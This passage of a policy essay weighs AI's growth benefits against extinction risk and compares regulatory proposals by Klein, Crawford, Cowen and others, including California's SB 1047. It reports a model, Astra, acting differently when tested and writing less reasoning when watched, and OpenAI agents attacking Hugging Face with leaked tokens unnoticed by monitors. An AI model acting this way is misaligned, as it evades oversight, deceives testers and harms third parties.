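Giving future people equal weight makes it harder to justify risking extinction for growth, because ordinary growth would make most of them rich anyway. Suppose AI could give everyone unlimited consumption tomorrow, and that without it consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year. If the curvature of utility is 2, getting rich early is worth a total of about seven years of life at the highest possible standard. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, extinction would eliminate all 1,000, so the highest acceptable risk is about 0.7 per cent. The limit is 1.4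 per cent for a future of 500 years and about 0.01 per cent for one of 50,000 years.

Clancy reports that Cowen expects humanity to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Even with such a short future, someone who accepted these assumptions would have to reject faster growth if it carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction. The value of growth is therefore not enough to justify Cowen's advice to go ahead with AI. He also has to believe that AI is quite unlikely to kill everyone, that holding back is dangerous too, or that AI would bring something growth alone wouldn't, such as much longer lives.

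Longer lives greatly raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. When he gives much more weight to the future and lets AI both halve the death rate and provide unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. The total gain is so large because every later generation benefits from the lower death rate. But Jones assumes that people who refuse AI will never find another way to halve the death rate or build a safer AI later.

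### AI now, later or never

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of delaying AI, and that it may be best to wait until researchers have made it safer. That option matters because taking the gamble now can be better than never having AI and still be worse than having safer AI in ten years.

For example, an AI might immediately make everyone ten times richer but carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction. This example assumes a curvature of 2, no ordinary growth, and a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, which matches Jones's assumptions about impatience and population. Using the AI now is then slightly better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better still if the delay reduces the risk to below about 9.3 per cent. People lose little by waiting because the average gain from such a dangerous AI is small, whereas even a slight improvement in safety affects their whole future.

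If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting does much more harm, because people whom AI could have saved die in the meantime. A ten-year delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. So the people who expect most from AI medicine have the strongest reason to oppose a pause, unless they think safety researchers would make a lot of progress during it.

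An economist's post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adapts Jones's model to decisions about pausing AI. In August 2025 the economist corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was optimal in some cases.

Jones's original paper also leaves out the option of governments spending more on safety during a delay. He took up the subject in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), which begins by comparing AI with Covid, when the United States gave up economic activity to save lives. By his earlier figures, if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, or two and a half years of average consumption.

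### Is standing still safe?

Delay can also be dangerous, because nuclear weapons or engineered viruses might destroy humanity in the meantime. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner used this point to argue that faster technological development usually makes long-term survival more likely.

In their simplest model, each level of technology, A, carries a certain yearly chance of catastrophe, δ(A). The probability of surviving forever is

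e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. X adds up the danger at every level of technology, multiplied by the time that humanity spends there. If humanity moves through a dangerous stretch twice as fast, it faces only half as much total risk there.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, or 95 per cent if faster growth shortens it to 50 years. If technology stops advancing halfway through, the yearly risk continues indefinitely, and the chance of surviving another 1,000 years is 37 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world that keeps returning to 1924. The danger might have been lower in 1924 than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century repeatedly.

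This works only if technology eventually becomes safe. To explain why it might, the pair add a policy choice, x, the share of potential consumption that society keeps after paying for safety measures and banning dangerous products:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

C is actual consumption, and δ̄, α and β are constants. More advanced technology is more dangerous, but giving up consumption can reduce the danger. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up a larger share. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. In the long run humanity has a chance of surviving only if the curvature of utility is greater than 1. High curvature, which makes Jones cautious about AI, also makes rich societies in this model willing to give up consumption for safety.

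In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year and the curvature at 1.5. Humanity then has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain compared with most estimates of AI risk. On these figures, an AI that moved the world ten years forward would improve humanity's chances only if its own chance of causing extinction were less than about 1.1 per cent. An AI that ended all other dangers at once could be worth a risk of up to 35 per cent, but only if nobody could make it safer first.

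The model also distinguishes the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. Nuclear weapons pose the first kind of danger, since they remain a threat for as long as they exist. AI may fit the second kind better, if the main risk is that the first superintelligent system has the wrong goals. If each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when people develop it, speed doesn't change the total risk. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, speed can increase the risk, and never developing the dangerous ones is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that Jones's AI model is the kind in which speed makes no difference.

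Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern technology as a whole, and they warn that speeding up only some technologies could reduce the chance of survival. They also assume good policy. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the first draft objected that rival countries may keep building dangerous weapons however rich they become, because each fears falling behind. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 version for making consumption the source of danger, when he thought technology was the more likely source. In the later version the danger depends on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers him.

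The newsletter Faster, please! took Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as support for faster AI development and warned that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". It also mentioned Jones's more cautious conclusions. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies adopt stricter rules. They add that if Andreessen is right to oppose heavy AI regulation, it is for reasons outside their paper.

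In December 2025, Cowen recommended on Marginal Revolution a new version of a paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who thank him for comments. They write in the abstract that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. The paper is good evidence against permanent stagnation, but it leaves open whether delaying one especially dangerous technology by a few years would help.

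### Would housing and drug rules hold back AI's gains?

All these calculations could also exaggerate how much growth AI would bring. The economist Eli Dourado argued in a January 2023 essay, "Heretical Thoughts on AI", that AI might change daily life a great deal and still disappoint economically. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up a large part of the economy, and in each, regulation often prevents people from using better technology. Even if AI could design an apartment block in an afternoon or propose a new drug, the building would still need to go through planning hearings and the drug through clinical trials. Cowen also expects bottlenecks to limit the gains from AI, though he puts less emphasis on regulation.

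Suppose people spend half their money in these four sectors, and AI makes everything else ten times cheaper. If they keep dividing their spending the same way, their consumption rises about 3.2 times, not tenfold. In the simple case at the start, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 28 to 16 per cent with logarithmic utility, but only from 13 to 10 per cent with a curvature of 2, because the first few doublings of consumption then matter most. If people can't easily replace housing and health care with cheaper software, the gains are smaller still.

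Slow clinical trials could matter more, because they would postpone the longer lives that justify large risks in Jones's model. Bottlenecks would reduce the benefits of AI without making it any less dangerous, since permitting rules wouldn't constrain a system that could kill everyone.

Dourado's argument gives both sides a reason to support the abundance movement's reforms. Faster permits and drug trials would let people benefit much more from safe AI. They would also raise living standards in the meantime, so people would lose less by waiting for AI to become safer. And new housing, unlike the AI in these models, makes people better off without any risk of extinction.

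## What do the leading writers want governments to do about AI?

Ezra Klein and Jason Crawford both want to make it easier to build homes and develop drugs, and both want AI companies to test their models before release. They disagree about what should happen when a model fails those tests. Klein would let Congress keep it off the market, but Crawford doesn't want any public body to have that power.

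### Klein's release standard

Klein explained his view in July 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He had earlier been sympathetic to slowing AI down, but he thought politicians would lose the argument if they simply promised to slow the companies down or demanded a pause because AI might kill everyone. He preferred that Congress slow companies down by making them build something better, telling them, "You need to achieve X before you can release a product."

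Klein's main example of a standard for AI systems was interpretability, the ability to explain how a system arrives at its answers. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, had made this a goal for AI law despite warnings that it might be impossible. Klein wanted it too, and thought Congress could win a political fight for a standard so strict that none of the major systems of 2023 would meet it. He admitted that interpretability might be too difficult, and said there were easier standards that would also slow companies down.

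He also wanted to make developers pay for more of the harm their models do. A manufacturer is liable if a microwave oven explodes because it was badly built, but not if somebody hits a neighbour with the oven. Klein would similarly make AI developers liable for harm that they should reasonably have predicted, tested for or prevented, and courts would decide what was reasonable. A company that expected a judge to examine its safety tests would have a reason to make them thorough.

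Klein applied this to jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He didn't think the models of 2023 could help someone much in building a bioweapon. If a model could, he said, it would be negligent to release it while jailbreaks still worked.

Liability has the same weakness as private insurance, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Klein's release standard avoids this problem because it applies before anyone is hurt.

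The host, Rob Wiblin, asked about having independent auditors test a model before its public release by trying to make it copy itself to new servers or help with a crime. Klein liked the idea in theory and wanted institutions that could attract talented auditors. But he had talked to some existing auditors and was far from convinced that they understood the models well enough. He worried about "audit-washing", in which a company points to a passed audit as proof of safety when the audit proves very little. He also asked how anyone could audit a system that kept learning after release. He thought there might not be many good policies left if AI kept improving exponentially, because in his experience policy always lags behind.

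### Crawford's tests without permission

Crawford described the policy he favours in June 2024 (Collier and Crawford). He wants thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and something like responsible scaling policies, in which a company announces which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. He also wants better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them.

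He opposes new agencies to regulate AI, especially any that must approve models before release, and most of all one that saw its job as ensuring models were "proven safe". He also opposes licences for training runs, advanced chips and the computer clusters that contain them, and he considers a global system for tracking them draconian. He warned effective altruists that unless they watched what happened to such proposals in real politics, they could become "neo-Luddites" in practice, even if they liked technology in theory.

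Crawford's view of public opinion helps explain this worry. He thinks that most people outside a small circle of technologists and economists don't see enormous value in progress, and that their attitude is a major cause of recent stagnation. A mob in San Francisco had recently set fire to a self-driving car. He complained that effective altruists rarely discuss public opinion. If voters are as hostile to technology as he thinks, they will keep pressing any agency that has the power to refuse permission to use that power.

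The two policies can fail in different ways. Suppose a company's tests find that a new model can usefully help someone make a pathogen, and that users can get around its safeguards one time in fifty. Under Crawford's policy, the company would decide under its own rules whether to release the model, and it might decide badly. Klein's policy could forbid the release until the safeguards met a legal standard. Now suppose another model is harmless, but nobody can explain how it works. Crawford would let the company sell it, while an interpretability rule would forbid the sale.

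### What happens when the tests are inconclusive?

Both men assumed that tests would reveal something useful, but *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a case in which they revealed less than anyone wanted. OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more safety tests, although no law required it to.

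The testers found that Astra detected it was being tested about half the time. They also read its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less of it when they told it that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that in 2025 OpenAI had changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

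The pause is some evidence for Crawford's approach, because it shows that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily at considerable cost. The release is stronger evidence against relying on that approach alone. A company that holds a model back can lose customers and researchers to its rivals every week, so it is likely to set aside its voluntary rules when competition is fiercest.

But Klein's standard would also have been hard to apply. If the law had banned only models that clearly failed a test, OpenAI could still have released Astra. If it had treated an inconclusive test as a failure, OpenAI would have had to wait, perhaps for years, until researchers found better tests, which would amount to the "proven safe" rule Crawford most wants to avoid. So the hardest disagreement between the two policies is over models that nobody knows how to judge, and legislators would have to decide in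 advance whether to let companies sell them.

### Does Klein's proposal contradict *Abundance*?

In *Build, Interrupted*, a 99% Invisible interview about the book he wrote with Derek Thompson, Klein argued that the biggest obstacles to building what people need are legal and procedural, and largely self-imposed. A law that kept every major AI system off the market could be another such obstacle. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared his AI standard to nuclear regulation. He acknowledged that building a nuclear plant in the United States is nearly impossible, but his point was that governments often make companies take the time to do a job properly.

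The book mostly criticizes procedures that nobody would defend. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), Klein gave the example of a planned $1.7 million public toilet in a San Francisco park, at a site that already had a water connection. The project involved seven to nine agencies, public comment periods and elaborate rules on contracts. Nobody had asked for all these steps, but officials had kept adding them. They defended the price partly by saying that earlier toilets had cost about the same and nobody had complained.

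A release standard for AI could let developers release any model they had shown to meet it, without hearings or delays caused by rival companies or neighbours. Housing reformers ask for something similar when they want cities to approve any building that meets their written rules. Klein's proposal is therefore compatible with his book if the standard is clear, developers can meet it, and meeting it makes people safer. Developers probably couldn't have met the requirement in his main example, which was that AI systems be interpretable. Klein said himself that companies didn't know how to do this, so the requirement would have worked as a pause.

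Klein has criticized California's environmental law, which lets opponents of an apartment building sue before it has harmed anyone. His liability proposal would also lead to lawsuits, but people would sue an AI company after suffering harm, and the company could keep selling its other products in the meantime.

When Cowen asked Klein which argument against the abundance agenda troubled him most, Klein said the agenda had no answer to the problem of "voice", meaning people's chance to object to projects that might harm them. He said China had built 23,000 miles of high-speed rail while California was failing to build 500, partly because the Chinese government could ignore people's rights. He wants a balance but doesn't claim to know exactly where it lies. AI makes this harder, because the people a dangerous model might harm could live anywhere, and a release standard set by Congress gives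 most of them no voice.

A release standard would also do little about another danger that worries Klein. In a discussion transcribed by StationLM, he described people handing control to AI systems through many small decisions, each of them sensible. After 20 to 40 years, or sooner, large parts of society might be run by systems that nobody controls or understands. He thought markets, corporations and geopolitics contributed more to this problem than the hidden workings of algorithms. A bank, a hospital and a welfare office could each add to the problem even if the models they bought had passed every test.

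### Cowen, Klein and the civil service

In 2023, Tyler Cowen advised going ahead with AI. When he interviewed Klein in March 2025, he asked how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. He suggested an answer: "We should just lay off people, right?" He then said layoffs might be the second or third step, but should come early.

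Cowen (2025), in *My excellent Conversation with Ezra Klein*, argued that in many parts of government a few people directing AI systems could replace a much larger staff. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was firing federal workers at the time. Cowen may have been exaggerating a little, since he wrote that he had tried to push Klein from a libertarian point of view to make the conversation more interesting, but he defended the idea at length. He noted that the image company Midjourney had employed eight people at the peak of its innovation, and he imagined a foreign aid agency with about 350 employees plus AGI that might give away more money than before. He argued that the government had accumulated at least 50 years of clutter, that only quite a lot of disruption would remove it, and that later administrations could rehire the people they needed.

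Klein wanted officials to decide what they would use AI for before they fired anyone. In drug development, for example, he expects AI to suggest many more molecules that are likely to work in the human body. Researchers will then need more laboratory animals and trial volunteers, and somebody will have to assess the results. Some parts of the government should therefore shrink and others should grow, and it's hard to tell which until the systems are in use. He also mentioned that some officials who had been recovering money for victims of financial scams had lost their jobs just as AI was about to make scams easier.

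Klein and Cowen agreed in part about government staffing. Klein called the rules for hiring and firing civil servants archaic and wanted managers to have far more freedom. He had no objection in principle when Cowen said the government should move staff to wherever the bottlenecks were, but he objected to firing people because of what AI might be able to do in 2027.

This also matters for AI safety, although they barely discussed catastrophic risk. Klein's release standard requires officials who can tell whether a company has met it, and people with that expertise are scarce and expensive. A government that fired staff early and rehired later would find it harder to keep such experts, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is finding now. But if Cowen is right that small teams with good AI can do the work of large ones, an AI regulator might not need to be very big.

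### Yglesias and the sceptics

In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) objected to dividing people into doomers and optimists. He compared AI safety rules to the regulation of electricity companies. An unregulated electricity industry would cause unacceptable pollution and many deaths, but nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an "electricity doomer". In his view, most people who worry about AI believe that powerful technology is dangerous if companies race ahead carelessly, not that humanity is doomed.

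He also thought that most of the supposed optimists didn't expect much from AI and doubted that anyone would build superintelligence. He called them "normalizers" because they had the same arguments about AI that they had about cryptocurrency or social media. Some worried about monopolies, some wanted to make money from start-ups, and some thought hostility to technology held society back.

Different expectations of AI explain much of the disagreement over policy. Someone who expects AI to be another useful kind of software will see no more need for a special regulator than there was for mobile phones. But this describes some opponents of regulation less well, such as Andreessen and Cowen, who do not think AI is trivial.

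In September 2026 a reader asked Yglesias about a common objection to slowing AI down. The reader wanted an international agreement but feared it would burst an AI bubble and wreck the economy. Yglesias did not say whether an agreement was a good idea, but replied that people exaggerate the economic danger because they subtract data centre construction, which accounts for a large share of recent growth, and conclude that growth would be much lower without it.

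If the economy is growing by 2 per cent a year and data centres account for half of that, growth wouldn't necessarily fall to 1 per cent without them. Other businesses could use many of the electricians, building materials and money that go into data centres, perhaps more cheaply than before. The change might still be painful, since electricians can't move to new projects immediately and a fall in share prices could make people spend less. Yglesias's argument weakens one reason for refusing to slow AI down, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing it.

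Rodriguez adds that governments could slow AI down by stopping companies from building more powerful models, while letting people keep using the existing ones for business, science and medicine. This would reduce the harm from a slowdown, although it wouldn't help a patient who needed a drug that only a better model could find.

### Noah Smith, Kelsey Piper and Jerusalem Demsas

The economics blogger Noah Smith, who supports much of the abundance agenda, became more worried about AI. In 2023 he published an essay titled "LLMs are not going to destroy the human race", referring to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2026 he wrote that things had become scarier, above all because someone might use AI to help design a deadly virus. This is a narrower fear than a superintelligence taking over the world, and a government could respond to it partly by screening DNA orders, which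 AI safety advocates and progress writers already support.

Kelsey Piper is a journalist who has warned about the risks of advanced AI for years. She now writes for *The Argument*, a magazine that Jerusalem Demsas founded in 2025. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026) lists Demsas, Klein and Thompson among the writers who turned several older ideas into the abundance movement. Yglesias had Piper on his podcast in March 2021 to explain why people should care about AI safety, and Klein interviewed her in March 2023. At least two of the movement's best-known writers therefore heard the case for AI risk from someone they took seriously, well before it became a major political subject.

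### The break-in of July 2026

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Klein predicted that an AI system would eventually cause a death, shut down some critical infrastructure or help with an enormous scam. Congress would then want to regulate AI quickly and would use whatever proposals were already available. Political scientists use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for this pattern, in which policy hardly changes for long periods and then changes in sudden bursts. Klein advised AI safety advocates to publish detailed plans and get to know the congressional staff who would need them. He said a report with only seven readers can be a success if five of them work on that subject for Congress.

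The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was milder than the events he had imagined, but it attracted a lot of attention. On 18 August Klein devoted an episode of The Ezra Klein Show to it, *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026). His guest was Helen Toner, who took part in the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. According to the programme's introduction, AI development doesn't seem to be on a safe path. In 2023 Klein had been unsure whether the next generation of language models would be much better than the last, and thought a great deal depended on that.

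A senior editor at The American Conservative, who usually treats Klein as an opponent, was embarrassed to agree with him about AI. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, he quoted Klein's argument that the physical world now depends on software, so people need AI systems to act reliably in it, but that these systems aren't doing so. He also complained that many people on the right had begun to dismiss all such warnings as "doomerism".

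The break-in also exposed a gap in the policies that Klein and Crawford had recommended. Klein's standard would apply before a company released a product, and Crawford wanted tests before release and monitoring afterwards. But the agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A law that regulated only the sale of AI models wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Basic isolation and monitoring, a much simpler precaution, might have helped. An interviewee in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* said that OpenAI had neglected both. One agent had written that it was using leaked access tokens to attack a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but no monitoring system alerted anyone to the message. Governments could require companies to isolate and monitor their agents during tests without deciding which models the public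 may use. Crawford might accept such a rule more readily than a licence, though somebody would still have to check that companies obeyed it.

### Thompson on the laboratories

Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people keep building something they think might destroy the world. In July more than 1,000 people, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI development would speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Thompson wrote that most of them then went back to work and boasted about their rapid progress.

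Thompson compared AI researchers to their own agents. OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages about what they were doing, and someone reading the messages could see how the agents' stated reasoning led to the attack. He suggested that an intelligent species in the distant future might read the researchers' letters and essays in the same way, and find that the researchers repeatedly said they shouldn't continue but continued anyway.

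While Thompson was writing, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps so quickly that people lose control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Thompson reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules.

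Thompson takes these fears seriously but also asks whether they rest on misconceptions about AI and about China. His comparison is a good argument against relying on AI labs to restrain themselves, but it doesn't prove that the labs are insincere. A researcher may honestly want everyone to slow down and still believe that if only one careful company stopped, less careful ones would take its place.

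Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, admitted that he hadn't thought much of Coxon's resignation when it happened. He had been talking to AI safety advocates for more than five years, so he was used to hearing that AI might kill everyone. He was surprised when the resignation became a huge national story, and decided that this familiarity had distorted his news judgement.

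### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

A few days later Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises its three steps:

1. Every leading laboratory would let independent evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would exempt them from competition law so that they could do so.
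3. The United States would seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending with a full pause.

Altman and Musk responded favourably, but President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that laboratories could slow down without anyone's approval. He considered their request for government help an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Amodei replied that they need at least an exemption from competition law, because a collective slowdown might otherwise count as illegal collusion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, asked why a few dominant companies should write the world's safety standards.

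Gomez and Sacks make the same argument against leading AI companies that abundance writers make against homeowners and doctors. The companies could keep out newcomers by writing rules that only they could afford to follow. But the first step in Amodei's plan would mainly impose costs on the leading companies. The second step is more suspect, since an agreement among competitors to limit progress would also protect whoever was ahead when it began.

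The columnist in the New Indian Express doubts that anyone could enforce a speed limit on AI. The Soviet Union and the United States could agree to limit missiles because each could count the other's by satellite. When countries banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests because they couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Governments would need inspectors inside the data centres or some way of tracking the chips, and Crawford has rejected chip tracking as a frightening expansion of surveillance.

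China may also refuse to slow down. The columnist describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two countries decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. In one outcome, the leading country pauses while the other races to catch up. In the model, the country behind stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips isn't enough. The columnist therefore thinks Amodei should have written less about restricting China's chips and more about sharing evidence of AI accidents with it.

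### Objections from the progress side

In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (21 September 2026), James Pethokoukis attacked people who wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Pethokoukis works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* He thinks people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of technological growth in a market economy were bound to demand a ban eventually. As his title suggests, he believes they now include people in the abundance movement.

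In his conversation with Cowen eighteen months earlier, Klein had named Pethokoukis as someone on the right he felt allied with. Klein and Pethokoukis want many of the same things in housing, energy and science. But a permanent ban is a much stronger measure than Klein's 2023 proposal, which would let companies release any system that met the standard. Someone could accept all of Pethokoukis's arguments against a ban and still support Klein's standard.

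Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, took a more moderate position in November in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026). He discusses a METR study that found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some AI safety advocates said the findings made them feel physically ill. Ball replied that sceptics had found weaknesses in the evidence, partly because Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version. He added that the company's growing spending on computing power might explain much of the improvement.

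Ball supports laws around the world to keep people in practical control of AI development. He thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI systems, however useful, direct the development of their successors with little human oversight. But he doesn't want governments to treat every use of AI in AI research as a danger, since researchers have long used AI this way. He compares the safety movement to the climate movement, which in his view began by opposing carbon emissions and ended up suspicious of energy use in general. He says Scott Alexander has also recently criticised the safety movement's direction. Ball particularly fears rules that would stop AI progress in medicine.

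Ball's job gives him an interest in the outcome, although he says the views are his own. His distinction is useful but may be hard to write into law. If an AI system designs and runs an experiment and recommends a change to the next model, and an engineer approves the change after looking at it for two minutes, it isn't clear that a person is in control. Legislators would have to say how much the engineer needs to understand, which brings back Klein's problem of explaining what an AI system is doing.

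Smith changed his mind the most between 2023 and 2026. Klein also became more worried, and by 2026 Thompson was writing about the danger at length. Yglesias had supported some safety regulation throughout. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, Cowen was still challenging people who fear AI to bet on their fears, and Pethokoukis still thought slowing down was a mistake. The table compares the policies these six writers support.

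| Writer | Date | View of the risk | Supports | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | July 2023 | Serious; more worried by August 2026 | Standards before release, developer liability, better auditors | Campaigning for a pause |
| Crawford | June 2024 | AI creates risks, as any new technology does | Testing, monitoring, scaling policies, stronger defences | Approval before release; licences for chips or training runs |
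| Cowen | 2023 to 2026 | Expects much more good than harm | Going ahead with AI; fewer civil servants | Holding AI back |
| Yglesias | 2024 to 2026 | Dangerous if companies race ahead heedlessly | Safety regulation, as for electricity | Leaving AI unregulated |
| Pethokoukis | September 2026 | Considers much of the alarm a panic | Growth driven by technology and markets | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
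| Ball | November 2026 | People could lose control of AI development | Laws that keep people in control | Treating all use of AI to improve AI as dangerous |

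## Do the AI safety bills create the veto points that abundance writers oppose?

Klein and Crawford gave general descriptions of the AI rules they wanted, while Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California Senate, wrote his into bills. Wiener is also one of the country's most successful opponents of local obstruction to housing, so his AI bills are a good test of whether safety rules have to work like the reviews and hearings he has spent years removing.

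### A housing reformer writes AI bills

Under Wiener's SB 35, passed in 2017, cities that fall behind their state housing targets must approve any apartment project that meets their written standards and the law's conditions on affordability and wages. These projects don't need an environmental review. Officials have 60 or 90 days, depending on the project's size, to identify any standard they think it breaks. If they miss the deadline, the law treats the project as complying. SB 79, passed in 2025, lets builders put up apartment blocks near major transit stops in the most urban counties, even where local zoning forbids them. Wiener discussed the 2025 reforms of the California Environmental Quality Act with Hanania in *Scott Wiener on the YIMBY Victory in California*.

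This record made him "one of the tech industry's favorite legislators" (Piper, 2024). Then he introduced SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most expensive AI models for catastrophic dangers, and much of the industry turned against him.

Wiener doesn't think the two causes conflict. He told Lawfare that SB 1047 grew out of conversations with people who worried that the country was relying on AI companies' non-binding pledges. "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand," he said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. After he won a seat in Congress in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) quoted a statement in which he listed his priorities, including building millions of homes and making sure that people, not massive corporations, decide what works for the country,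 "including on AI".

That last phrase suggests a common principle, that a few people should not decide for many others. A few neighbours can decide whether hundreds of strangers get somewhere to live, and a few companies can decide how much danger everyone else has to accept from AI. But people who oppose apartment blocks also say that residents, not corporations, should decide. Whether Wiener's AI bills would give objectors the same power that neighbours have over housing depends on what the bills require.

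### What SB 1047 required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered some versions that another company had modified by fine-tuning, or further training, if that cost more than $10 million. A developer had to do the following:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan that explained how the company would test it.
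2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
3. Within 30 days after release, send the state Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.
4. Every year, review the safeguards and hire an independent auditor.
5. Within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident, report it to the Attorney General.

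A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes committed by AI. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The central rule barred anyone from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

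The developer made this judgement first, and no official had to approve it. The Attorney General could challenge it in court and ask for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

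Under SB 1047, the company in the earlier pathogen example would have had to decide whether the risk left by its imperfect safeguards was reasonable, knowing that a judge might later disagree. The same standard would have applied to inconclusive tests, so a court would have asked whether OpenAI took reasonable care with Astra rather than treating the testers' uncertainty as an automatic failure.

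### How the bill changed before the veto

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were closer to what Crawford fears. They would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive companies' safety documents and required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped both provisions on 15 August 2024, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Companies would instead publish their safety plans, with sensitive details removed, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

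He also changed the legal standard. Instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models didn't pose an unreasonable risk, companies would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent one. According to a Brookings analysis, the new standard was probably less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. The analysis also disputed the claim that the perjury clause would have sent developers to jail for honest mistakes.

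Some of the changes came from Anthropic. TechRepublic reported that the company had persuaded Wiener to remove the threat of legal action by the Attorney General, but the final bill kept the Attorney General's power to sue. It limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

The final bill also kept part of the proposed regulator. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations written by another state agency. From 2027, that agency would have updated the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. It couldn't have lowered the $100 million threshold, which would have risen with inflation. If the agency had missed its deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force.

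The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

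### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

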